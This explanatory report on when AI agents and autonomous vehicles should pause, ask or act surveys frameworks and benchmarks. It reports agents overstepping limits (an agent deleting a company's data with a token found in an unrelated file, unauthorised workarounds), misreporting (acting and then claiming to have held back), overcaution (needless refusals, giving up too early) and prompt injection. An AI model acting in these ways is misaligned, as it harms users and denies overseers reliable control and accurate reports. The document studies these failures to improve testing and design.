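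Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford Law School, points out that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Clearing them could require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the remote staff and the software treat each car separately. A minimal risk condition has the same weakness because it covers only one vehicle's risk of a crash, not the delay to an ambulance waiting behind it.

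The overload made it harder to correct the cars as well as to give them permission to proceed. SFCTA reports that, at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said the surge in requests had delayed answers on its hotline for first responders. Firefighters who needed a car moved were competing for attention with cars awaiting answers. A separately staffed line would have preserved at least one way to correct the cars.

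Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution early in its deployment, and that they worked during smaller outages. It has since begun giving its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". This fits the calculations above, since the information can make a car more likely to be right, and a car has less reason to wait for a reply when one is unlikely. But Waymo's account doesn't include the number of requests, how many prevented a mistake, or how often cars crossed wrongly without asking. Those figures would show whether the old threshold was too high on an ordinary day or only during a blackout.

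## Where to place the check, and which design principles have been proposed

Waymo built its confirmation requests into its cars. The designer of a software agent has to decide where to put a similar check. They can train the model to hold back at the right times, tell it to in written instructions, or add ordinary software that inspects each action the model chooses before it takes effect.

### Training, instructions or software

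A model trained to ask before a risky step may do so even in situations nobody thought to list. Partly for this reason, *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, relies mainly on judgment. Anthropic uses the document at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to write practice conversations and rank possible responses.

The company is wary of training a model to follow unexplained rules, because even a narrow rule can have broad effects. In its example, a model trained to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even when this isn't in the person's interest, may learn that covering itself matters more than meeting the person's needs. An agent trained to ask before every deletion could learn the same thing.

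Training can also make a model too willing to act. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite evidence that people who rate a model's responses tend to prefer confident ones that complete the task, so the model learns to go along with the user, which in an agent leads to actions. A company that pays to use someone else's model often can't retrain it. The company also can't simply rely on the developer's description of how the model is meant to behave, since Anthropic and OpenAI both warn that their models don't always behave as intended.

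Instructions are easy to write and change. A developer puts them in the system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian consider this enough for many routine, low-stakes tasks. But the model also reads web pages, tool results and messages from strangers, any of which may contain text that causes it to ignore its instructions. An essay from the Modern War Institute describes a 2025 intrusion in which attackers tricked a model into treating a hostile task as an approved one. It argues that safeguards inside a system miss the same things the system misses, which is a problem for training as well as for instructions.

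Most frameworks for building agents let a developer run code just before and after each tool call. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian favour putting the check there because it runs on every call, a prompt can't make the model skip it, and the developer can make it stricter for some tools without changing the model.

However, the code only checks calls to the tools it covers. The PocketOS agent deleted the company's data with a token it had found in an unrelated file. A check on a "delete database" tool would have missed this unless it also covered the tool the agent used to send the command. The Modern War Institute essay adds that checking each action separately can miss harm that comes from the sequence. For example, a check might let an agent delete a database's backups because the database still exists, and then let it delete the database because the check's rules were written for databases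 that have backups.

### The informed abstention framework

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call the pause they propose informed abstention. Software imposes it and directs the agent to a recovery step, which depends on the kind of gap:

- A **specification gap** means that the call lacks information the tool requires. For example, a user says "Give Sarah a $500 bonus", but the company employs two people called Sarah and the payment tool also requires a reason. The agent should ask for the missing details by name and say what it will do once it has them.
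- A **verification gap** means that the agent can't confirm a fact it is relying on, or can't tell whether its last action worked. It should make one limited check, then continue if that settles the matter and hand over to a person if it doesn't.
- An **authority gap** means that the next step would create a commitment or make a high-impact change that the user hasn't explicitly approved. The agent should prepare the action, state exactly what it will change, and ask for approval.

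The tool's requirements determine what is missing, so the check doesn't depend on the model's confidence, which is useful when the model is overconfident. But code that looks for empty fields can't distinguish a value the user supplied from one the agent guessed. If the database agent wrongly guesses "staging-1", the field is filled and the first check passes. The developer might still notice the mistake when the agent names staging-1 in its request for approval to delete it.

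For each pause, the software also records the time, the tool, the unmet condition, the user's message, the recovery step and its result. Without this record, a deliberate pause can look like a crash. A team can use the records to find tools that block too many legitimate requests.

### Checking for authorisation

Simple code can detect an empty field, but checking for approval means interpreting what somebody wrote. One method is to look for words such as "yes", "confirm" or "proceed". Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that this method could reject "go ahead and delete the staging database as we discussed". The method could also accept "yes, but keep the backups" as approval to delete everything.

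They recommend using a second model, called a guard, to judge whether the user has approved the specific action. They argue that the guard should see only the user's message, so that hostile text elsewhere in the conversation can't influence it. In their experiment, however, the guard read the whole conversation. It probably needed to, because a reply such as "Yes, confirmed" doesn't show what the user confirmed. A designer could instead have ordinary code give the guard only the exact action and the user's reply to it.

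How strict the guard should be depends on the action. If it blocks an approved deletion, the system only has to ask again, so the trade-off is the same as between asking and acting. The guard should therefore allow a deletion only when the estimated probability that it was approved is above about 98.9%. For restarting a test server, where a mistake might lose only 5, a probability above 60% would be enough.

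The guard doesn't establish that the user was entitled to give approval. The company's ordinary access controls should determine that, since they can reject a request regardless of what the conversation contains.

Approval also has to come from a kind of message that carries authority. OpenAI gives tool results and quoted text no authority by default, so a note in the database's description that reads "approved for deletion" isn't permission. The note may still be good evidence that nobody needs the database.

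Some organisations don't give approval in a form that software can check. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian acknowledge that their framework favours explicit, documented permission, while in some workplaces people give approval informally, share responsibility for it, or give it afterwards. An agent that required a written "yes" there would block work that everybody considered approved.

### Comparing instructions with a software check

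Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested their framework on 144 simulated scenarios involving personnel records, servers and databases. In 120 hazardous scenarios, the correct response was to pause. Of these, 36 had a specification gap, 54 an authority gap and 24 a verification gap. The other six appear to involve attempts to slip a harmful command into a request. In the remaining 24 of the 144 scenarios, the user had explicitly approved the action, so the correct response was to carry it out.

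They ran seven models under three conditions. In the baseline, they used the system prompt to tell the agent to proceed efficiently and not delay. In the second condition, they told it to avoid guessing and to make sure that the user wanted any sensitive operation. In the third, they added the software check. Each cell in the table gives the share of hazardous scenarios that the agent or software blocked, followed by the share of safe tasks that the agent completed.

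| Model | Baseline | Cautious instructions | Instructions and software check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% / 79.2% | 83.3% / 4.2% | 90.0% / 91.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.3% / 70.8% | 77.5% / 79.2% | 90.0% / 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% / 91.7% | 63.3% / 83.3% | 87.5% / 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.2% / 25.0% | 75.8% / 4.2% | 90.8% / 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% / 29.2% | 75.8% / 8.3% | 90.0% / 79.2% |
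| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 45.8% | 81.7% / 62.5% | 90.8% / 91.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.2% / 54.2% | 77.5% / 66.7% | 88.3% / 83.3% |

Cautious instructions made every model block hazardous actions more often, but their effect on safe tasks varied widely. GPT-4o completed 19 of the 24 safe tasks without the instructions and only one with them, while GPT-5.4-mini and both Gemini models completed more with them. A team that changes models therefore can't assume that its old prompt will work the same way.

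With the software check, each of the seven models blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions and completed 75–92% of safe tasks. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe the check as safer and far more usable than instructions alone. It was safer for every model, but Llama completed fewer safe tasks with it than with instructions alone.

GPT-4o's drop to 4.2% may also look worse than it was. The test counted an unnecessary request for confirmation as a failure, like an outright refusal. Each scenario ended with the agent's reply, so the results don't show how many tasks the agent would have completed if the user had said "yes" again.

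This strongly affects whether the instructions were worth having. With the database payoffs, blocking another 30% of hazardous actions gains 0.30 × 190 = 57 per hazardous request, while losing another 75% of safe tasks loses 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 per safe request. The instructions are then better than the baseline if more than about 12% of requests are hazardous. If the agent only needed one more "yes" for those tasks, the loss is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 per safe request, and the threshold drops to about 3%.

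The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the software. In the third condition, the prompt also included an instruction not to ask again if the user had already approved an action. That instruction alone may have restored many of the safe tasks, but Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian didn't test it without the software.

The scoring method also differed between conditions. For the first two, GPT-4o judged only the agent's final reply and counted it as a block if the agent asked any question before acting. For the third, messages from the software and records of tool calls determined the score in most cases.

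An action could count as "blocked" even if the software didn't prevent it. The verification check could run after an action, so an agent that restarted a server and then warned that it couldn't confirm the restart counted as having blocked it. On the other hand, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute the 9–12.5% of hazardous scenarios that the check missed to agents that refused without calling a tool. If they are right, the agents took no harmful action in those cases, but their refusals left no record.

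The results for safe tasks are particularly uncertain. Even if the 24 safe tasks were independent, completing 22 of them would be consistent with a true completion rate from about 74% to 98%. They probably weren't independent, because Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian started with 24 scenarios and had a model write five paraphrases of each, which suggests that the safe tasks came from only about four original scenarios.

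Somebody also has to set up the software by specifying, for each tool, the required fields, whether the action needs approval, and which facts to verify. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian think that a small team could do this for a fixed set of tools, but that an agent with hundreds of different tools would need experts with the authority to set policy in each area. A designer could start with the few tools whose effects nobody can undo, and rely on training and instructions for the rest.

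### The proposed principles side by side

Wherever designers put the check, they have to decide when it should make the agent hold back. Microsoft's 2019 guidelines for human–AI interaction advise designers to time a system's actions and interruptions to suit what the user is doing. Under the same guidelines, a system that is uncertain about the user's goals should ask which goal they mean or "gracefully degrade", meaning provide a reduced service.

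*ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025) sets out six principles for agents, covering actuation (carrying out tasks), disambiguation, evaluation, personalisation, transparency and safety. Under these principles, an agent should clarify and confirm what the user wants "whenever uncertainty could alter the outcome".

David Forbes goes further in *Authority, Refusal, and Resilience in Autonomous Systems* (2026), a dissertation on the open research repository Zenodo. He argues that many failures happen because systems have authority they shouldn't have, not because they lack ability. His work is independent and conceptual. Nobody has tested it, and Forbes notes that it has had no formal peer review.

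These principles, the informed abstention framework and the two companies' documents have different implications for the database agent.

| Source | What the database agent should do | Does the expected-value calculation agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Ask which database the developer means, or do something less drastic | Yes, if the developer can answer or the lesser action does little harm |
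| D'Oro and colleagues | Ask whenever the answer could change which database it deletes | Only between probabilities of 0.20 and 0.989 |
| Anthropic | Avoid irreversible harm and needless questions, and stop when an authorised person says so | Mostly, but it can favour ignoring an unreliable person |
| OpenAI | Ask if the deletion depends on an assumption, and fill in minor details itself | Yes, if it compares the likely loss with the interruption |
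| Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian | Make one check, then get explicit approval for this deletion | Usually, but not when the agent is almost certain |
| Forbes | Lose the power to delete as uncertainty grows, and treat refusal as correct | Only if refusing does little harm |

### How much uncertainty justifies a question

Taken literally, D'Oro and colleagues' principle would make an agent ask far too often, because uncertainty could alter the outcome of almost any action. An agent with a 0.995 probability of having the right database might still be wrong, but deleting is better than asking. The principle also applies equally to deleting data and choosing a font, although a wrong font takes seconds to correct.

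OpenAI expects an agent to fill in missing details while controlling side effects, which is closer to the calculation. The agent could choose a name for its log file by itself, but should ask which database to delete. OpenAI says that actions such as sending an email or deleting a file need extra care because they are hard to undo.

D'Oro and colleagues also propose that an agent should learn the user's preferences and use them to interpret unclear requests, so that it needs to ask fewer questions. If the developer has always used "old" to mean the least-used database, the agent can be more confident that they mean it this time. But knowing what the user usually wants doesn't give the agent permission to act. If the company's rules require approval for every deletion, an agent that has deleted ten databases with approval still needs approval for the eleventh.

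### Doing less instead of stopping

Microsoft's guideline gives the agent another option when it can't reach anyone. Suppose it can take the database offline without deleting the data. This gains 6 if it has the right database, since some charges continue, and loses 20 if it has the wrong one, because a service stops until somebody notices. At a probability of 0.90, taking it offline is worth

0.90 × 6 − 0.10 × 20 = 3.4,

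compared with 0 for declining and −10 for deleting. If the developer's instruction covers it, this is the best choice at probabilities between about 0.77 and 0.977. An agent that can only delete or decline misses this opportunity.

If the developer can answer, asking is still better at 0.90, with a value of 7. The agent also needs to consider when to ask. Horvitz, for example, raised LookOut's threshold when users were concentrating on something else. If a question can wait until the developer finishes a meeting, asking it may subtract less than 2 from the value.

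### Fixed rules or judgment

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want the organisation that deploys an agent to decide which actions need approval. They argue that a model can misjudge what is sensitive or be persuaded that a risky action is routine. Anthropic generally prefers judgment to rules because rules can't anticipate every situation and can do harm when followed rigidly.

They disagree less about deletions than this suggests. Anthropic accepts clear rules when errors are severe, when the model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. Deleting live data can meet all three conditions.

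Requiring approval for every deletion can do more harm than good if the agent is rarely wrong. Suppose an agent makes 200 deletions, and we count each interruption as 2 units of harm and each wrong deletion as 190. Asking every time then does 400 units of harm. If the agent is right 99.5% of the time, asking prevents one wrong deletion on average, which avoids only 190 units. If it is right only 98% of the time, asking prevents four on average and avoids 760. A designer who doesn't trust the agent's confidence therefore has a good reason to require approval, provided that the person answering catches the mistakes.

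### When a person tells the agent to stop

Anthropic doesn't want Claude to undermine appropriate human oversight, such as an authorised person telling it to stop, even if Claude is confident that it is right. In that situation, an expected-value calculation can favour ignoring the person.

Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that it has the right database, and asks a reviewer who makes the wrong decision 5% of the time. If the reviewer says stop, the probability that the database is the right one falls to

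(0.999 × 0.05) / (0.999 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 0.95),

or about 0.98. This is still above the threshold of 0.95, so by the calculation alone the agent should delete the database anyway.

That conclusion depends on the agent's original estimate of 99.9%. If the agent was overconfident and the true probability was 95%, the reviewer's decision lowers it to 50%, and deleting the database is worth −90. Anthropic gives priority to oversight because training is imperfect and a model may have mistaken views or harmful values. People can't rely on an agent with those faults to judge when a person's "stop" is a mistake. The developer has also withdrawn permission by saying stop, so deleting the database would be unauthorised even if the agent were right.

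Anthropic doesn't ask for blind obedience, so an agent that stops when told to can still say that it disagrees and show the evidence. If the reviewer was wrong, they can then approve the deletion, and their mistake will only have delayed it.

### When refusing is correct

Forbes objects to treating every refusal as a failure or as excessive caution. He argues that a system that can't refuse, wait or give up authority will fail by continuing. This is a fair criticism of a designer who counts only completed tasks. If the database agent has no permission to delete anything, refusing is the right result, not a missed gain of 10.

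But his principle that authority should shrink under uncertainty doesn't distinguish a lack of permission from a lack of knowledge. In the earlier example of the full storage account, an agent that was 90% sure and couldn't ask anyone did less harm by deleting a database than by letting the backups fail. If the developer has authorised that deletion, the agent lacks only certainty, so refusing is the worse choice.

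OpenAI's rule for conflicts between its highest-level principles, that the model should default to inaction, has a similar weakness. Inaction is predictable and usually does little harm in a conversation, but it would be a poor default for a drone that falls when its battery runs out. Forbes says he isn't advocating inaction, and he includes a safe mode among the forms of restraint. He doesn't disclose an implementation, so a designer would still have to decide how uncertain the system must be before it loses each permission.

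Forbes's other rule, that authority must never increase implicitly, is easier to apply. The database agent shouldn't treat an unanswered request as approval, or use a more powerful token just because it finds one. The rule resembles Oktenli's argument for restoring permissions slowly. The calculation gives no reason to reject it, since an agent doesn't gain permission to act by being more likely to be right.

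The principles also conflict over whether an agent may stop without saying so. Forbes lists silence as a form of restraint alongside refusal, while Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want an agent to name the missing condition whenever it pauses. Silence may make sense for a networked machine whose out-of-date instructions could mislead other machines. It is a bad choice for the database agent, because the developer may assume that the deletion has freed enough storage for tonight's backups. A one-line message would let them free the space another way.

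## Testing whether a system holds back at the right times

After choosing a principle and building a check, a team still has to test how the system behaves. The usual test measures the share of tasks an agent completes. This score can hide whether the agent abstains too often or too rarely.

### Why completion scores reward guessing

Suppose that in a test, the database agent must delete "the old staging database" when two candidates are equally likely and nobody is there to answer questions. An agent that guesses completes the task half the time and scores 0.5 on average, while an agent that asks scores 0. With the usual payoffs of 10 for deleting the right database and −190 for deleting the wrong one, guessing is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 190 = −90, so the test gives the higher score to the more harmful choice.

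Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian find the same incentive in well-known benchmarks. AgentBench's database tasks compare the final table with the correct one, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores as well as one that checked it. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, limits the number of steps, and every check uses a step. They also cite work showing that graders of web agents give the same score of zero to an agent that abstains and one that leaks a user's credit card details.

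Tests of single answers have this problem too. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) examines four widely used benchmarks and finds that none gives credit for declining to answer. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess scores 0.25 on average and declining scores 0. If developers also train a model on such a benchmark, the model learns to guess.

A completion score can even reward doing nothing. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite an agent that returned only empty responses but scored 38% on τ-bench's customer-service tasks, higher than GPT-4o, because the grader only checked for a match with the expected result.

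### One task to carry out and one to withhold

Testers can avoid these problems with matched pairs of tasks. In one task, the developer asks the agent to delete staging-1, a database nobody has used since March. The other task is the same except that a service connected to staging-1 yesterday. The agent passes the pair only if it deletes the database in the first task and holds back in the second.

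An agent that always acts or always declines gets half the tasks right but passes no pairs. If an agent ignores the details and acts at random with probability a, it passes a pair with probability a(1 − a), which is at most 0.25.

The two tasks have to be nearly identical, or an agent could pass for the wrong reason. If all the dangerous tasks in a test mentioned live data and none of the safe ones did, an agent could score well by stopping whenever it saw the word "live".

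Testing only cases where a system should hold back can also make a poor remedy look good. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 bug reports that needed no change to the code, such as reports of bugs already fixed. The agents often changed the code anyway. Telling them to reproduce the bug first helped somewhat, but it also led them to leave partly fixed bugs alone, which a test using only fully fixed bugs would not have shown.

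### What AgentAbstain found

Liu and colleagues built AgentAbstain from 263 matched pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments, including flight bookings, shop orders and file systems. The two tasks in each pair differ by a single change to the instruction, the data or the tools, which gives the agent one of eight reasons to hold back. The last column shows the share of pairs in which agents got both tasks right, averaged over 17 models.

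| Reason to hold back | Example of the change | Both tasks right |
|---|---|---|
| A detail is missing | The request no longer includes the booking number | 51% |
| The action is ambiguous | "Save the draft" becomes "finalize" it, which could mean sending it | 39% |
| Requirements conflict | The user wants a nonstop flight with at least one stop | 33% |
| The stakes are high | The request now includes deleting a whole folder | 36% |
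| A tool is missing | The agent has no way to make a required eligibility check | 67% |
| A tool fails | The only search tool always returns an error | 56% |
| Evidence conflicts | A location log shows two places at the same time | 28% |
| A risk emerges | The records carry a tag that forbids sharing them | 55% |

In the first five rows, the agent can notice the problem before it uses any tools, while in the last three it can notice only during the task. This timing made less difference than the kind of problem, and agents did worst when requirements or pieces of evidence contradicted each other.

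Liu and colleagues use two checks to score tasks that ask the agent to change something. A program searches the agent's action log for critical actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file. A language model then judges, from the agent's final message alone, whether the agent held back. To pass a task on which it should hold back, the agent must take no critical action and must also refuse, ask a question or point out the problem. About half the task pairs ask only for a report or an analysis, and these are scored by the language model alone.

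On average, the models were right on 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out, but only 59.1% of those where they should hold back. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, getting both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. Gemini was right on 90.5% of the tasks to carry out and 65.4% of those where it should hold back, while Opus was right on 76.5% and 79.0%. Opus was the only model that did better at holding back than at acting.

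Being good at a task did not make a model better at recognising when not to do it. If Gemini's results on the two halves were unrelated, it would pass about 0.905 × 0.654, or 59%, of the pairs, and its actual pass rate was almost exactly that. DeepSeek V4 Pro was better than the older V3.2 at carrying out tasks (87.0% against 82.4%) but worse at holding back (42.8% against 52.1%), a decline that a completion score alone would not show.

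The models were also no better at holding back when a mistake would change something. They were right on 58.5% of those tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that asked only for information. An agent that set its threshold for acting by the possible harm should have been more careful on the tasks where a mistake would change something.

### Acting first and then claiming to have held back

In tasks where agents should have held back, they did so and said so in 59.9% of runs. In another 17.8%, they stopped without saying so, which counts as a failure but does less harm than going ahead. They went ahead without objecting in 19.7%.

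In the remaining 2.6%, or 115 runs, agents acted and then claimed to have held back. Seven models similarly cancelled a user's flight booking before pointing out that the requirements for the new flight contradicted each other. A judge who read only the final message could mistake this for caution. A program that read only the log would count a run as a success even if the agent stopped without saying so.

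Requiring the two checks to agree caught 98 of the 115 cases. The other 17 passed because they came from tasks that asked only for information. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had the highest rates of this failure, about 10% and 9% on tasks that change something.

In 74% of failures where the reason to hold back emerged during the task, the agent had already seen that reason in a tool's output and went ahead anyway. In one case, GPT-5.4 read out a label marking a document as confidential and then produced the protected content. Giving such an agent more checks to run would achieve little, because it ignores the results.

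### How soon agents stop

Han Luo, Bingbing Wen and Lucy Lu Wang studied the same problem at about the same time in *Agentic Abstention* (2026). According to Liu and colleagues, the paper adapted existing tests of online shopping, command-line work and question answering so that some tasks became impossible, either because the request was vague or rested on a false premise, or because an item or a prerequisite was missing. It then measured whether agents stopped and how quickly.

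AgentAbstain covers more reasons to stop, such as high stakes and conflicting evidence, and requires the agent to get both halves of a pair right. But it doesn't measure how quickly the agent stops. An agent passes even if it learns at step 4 that the only search tool is broken and tries it 20 more times before reporting the problem. Luo and colleagues' approach would record that delay.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, measure both stopping too late and stopping too early. They gave eight models 102 software repair tasks and introduced faults, such as files the agent had no permission to change. For each run with a lasting fault, they marked the step at which the agent had enough evidence to identify the fault.

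When only outside help could fix the fault, agents had enough evidence to stop in 98.6% of runs, after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made about 39 more tool calls, and 34% of runs continued until the agent reached a limit. All the unauthorised workarounds that Chen and colleagues detected came after the agent had enough evidence. Giving agents a tool for requesting human help, and instructions for using it, cut the share of runs that reached a limit to 6.7%.

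But the tool also made some agents give up too soon. In nine runs, GPT-5.6 Terra asked for help and submitted no repair, although the fault would have cleared after two failed attempts. Its success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. In a test with only permanent faults, the tool would have looked like a clear improvement.

Chen and colleagues also had a model rate 3,149 of the requests for help. By its ratings, 74.1% contained enough information for the next person to act. Agents nearly always identified the fault, but 35.7% of the requests didn't fully describe what the agent had already done and checked.

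### Results for newer models

The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models that AgentAbstain tested are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so its scores don't cover GPT-5.6, GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5. Later studies include some of these newer models but measure different things. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra never reached the limit, even without the tool for requesting help. This suggests that newer models may stop sooner, but the tests covered only software repairs.

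Song and colleagues included GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 in their study of everyday tasks. When a user's requirements conflicted, most GPT and Claude models explained the conflict and suggested an alternative. Qwen's and Google's models more often broke or changed a requirement without making this clear. The study describes habits but doesn't score whether holding back was right. Models' descriptions of their own behaviour matched what they usually did on only about half of the 23 habits examined, so asking a model whether it would hold back can't replace testing it.

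### Tests for over-abstention

Researchers first studied over-abstention in chatbots. OR-Bench collects harmless requests that models are likely to refuse, and XSTest uses safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that such tests can't measure how often a model goes ahead when it should refuse.

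Agents can also be too cautious. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) tests agents on safe and unsafe versions of a task when important evidence is missing. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash held back in 55.3% of the safe versions when it couldn't recover the evidence, and in 30.8% when it could. An agent that can't find out whether an action is safe may be right to hold back, so the 30.8% is the clearer sign of excessive caution. GPT-6-Luna got only the unsafe version right more often than it got both right. AgentAbstain found that most models were too ready to act, so a designer shouldn't assume that a newer model errs in the same direction as older ones.

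An agent that heeds every warning is easy to obstruct, because an unfounded warning can make it withhold a legitimate action. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) studies this problem using pairs like AgentAbstain's, and tests a procedure in which the agent checks a warning against reliable records before holding back. A test should therefore include unfounded warnings as well as valid ones.

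### How often requests should be withheld

Matched pairs give equal weight to acting and holding back, but most requests in real use are probably fine to act on. Which agent is better depends on how often holding back is the right choice.

Suppose a right action is worth 10, a wrong one −190 and holding back 0. Agent A carries out 80% of the tasks it should do and holds back on 60% of those it should not. Agent B carries out 60% of the tasks it should do and holds back on 95% of those it should not. If each pair contains one task of each kind and an agent's results on the two are independent, A gets both right in 48% of pairs and B in 57%.

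If 5 of every 100 requests should be withheld, A gains 95 × 0.80 × 10 = 760 and loses 5 × 0.40 × 190 = 380, for a net gain of 380. B gains 570 and loses 47.5, for a net gain of 522.5.

| Agent | Value per 100 requests if 5% should be withheld | Value if 1% should be withheld |
|---|---|---|
| A | 380 | 716 |
| B | 522.5 | 584.5 |
| Always acts | 0 | 800 |
| Always holds back | 0 | 0 |

B is better when the agent should hold back on more than about 2.9% of requests, and A is better below that. At 1%, an agent that always acts beats both, although it would pass no pairs. A random request is then safe with probability 0.99, already above the action threshold of 0.95, so an agent has to be quite good at spotting the exceptions before holding back is worthwhile. A good average result doesn't justify acting without authorisation.

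The same calculation ranks the two leading models in AgentAbstain differently at different rates. At 1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro would earn about 830 per 100 requests and Claude Opus 4.7 about 717. At 5% they are nearly equal, at about 531 and 527, and at 10% Opus leads by about 290 to 157. These figures are rough, partly because AgentAbstain counts a silent halt as a failure even though a halt would not incur the loss of 190.

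The comparison also depends on what happens after the agent holds back. Suppose both agents ask a question instead of declining, the user answers truthfully, and each question lowers the value by 2. At 1%, A's total rises to about 873 and B's to about 899, so B is now better. B's extra caution lowers its total much less when the user can correct it with one word. A test that ends with the agent's question can't measure this effect.

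### Objections to these tests

The judge is a language model and may be wrong or biased. In AgentAbstain, GPT-5.4 wrote the tasks, judged the responses and was one of the 17 models tested. It disagreed with the majority of three human raters on 4 of 200 responses, and with a separate group of outside raters on 2 of 80. It ranked seventh, so it doesn't seem to have favoured itself much. But the choice of judge affects the scores: Gemini 3.1 Pro passed about 55% of pairs with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge and 64% with GLM-5. A difference of a few points between two models therefore means little, but the average gap of 21 points between acting and holding back is probably too large to be due to the judge.

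Simulated tools are simpler than real ones. AgentAbstain's tools always respond the same way in the same situation, and nothing changes unless the agent changes it. The log check also compares only tool names, not the details the agent entered, so an agent that deleted staging-2 instead of staging-1 could still pass. Simulations are necessary because nobody can responsibly test wrong deletions on live data, but their results are better for comparing agents than for predicting how often one will fail in use.

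People may also disagree about what the agent should have done. Three of the authors each judged at least 94 of a sample of 100 pairs to be well designed, but all three agreed on only 89. They disagreed more over ambiguous requests. In one pair, the user tells the agent to copy a file into an archive folder and then permanently delete everything in the folder above it. This would also delete the copy, so the user has probably made a mistake and the agent has good reason to ask, even though the instruction looks clear enough to follow.

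Other cases depend on an organisation's rules. A company that requires approval for every payment should label a test differently from one that lets its agents pay small bills. Liu and colleagues suggest basing future tests on such policies.

### A test procedure

A team can test its own agent, drone or vehicle in these steps:

1. **Estimate the mix of requests.** Review a sample of real requests, have people decide which ones the system should have withheld, and put rough values on right actions, wrong actions and delays.
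2. **Write matched pairs.** Change one thing in each, and cover missing facts, unclear wishes and missing authorisation. Have at least two people label both versions before they see what the system does, and set aside the cases on which they can't agree.
3. **Simulate the people and the services.** Include a user who can answer questions, and continue the test after the answer to see whether the system finishes the task.
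4. **Add delays and failures.** Make these matched pairs too, as in the table below.
5. **Repeat the runs.** When Liu and colleagues ran their tasks three times with two models, individual results changed from run to run, although the average moved by only about 3 points or less.
6. **Score the effects before the explanation.** Check what changed in the environment, including the exact database or amount of money, then whether the final message was accurate. Have people review a sample of the judge's verdicts.
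7. **Calculate the value at several rates.** Compare the system with one that always acts, one that always holds back and one that always asks.

| Disturbance | The system should go ahead | The system should hold back |
|---|---|---|
| An approval arrives two hours late | Nobody has used the database in the meantime | A team has connected to it since |
| A payment request times out | The service confirms that it rejected the payment | The payment may still be in progress |
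| A tool returns an error | The next attempt works | Every attempt fails |
| The link fails before a close approach | The operator gave permission in advance and its conditions still hold | The crane has started to move |
| The link returns | Readings stay clean for the required time | One clean reading arrives between bursts of interference |

For a drone or a car, the test should also score the fallback. The tester should cut the link at several points in the flight, including halfway through the gap, and cut only one direction of the link at a time.

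To show with 95% confidence that a system wrongly acts in fewer than 1% of the cases where it should hold back, a team needs to test it on about 300 such cases with no failures. The cases must be independent, not paraphrases of a few scenarios. The team should also keep some test pairs out of development and rerun them whenever the model, instructions or tools change.
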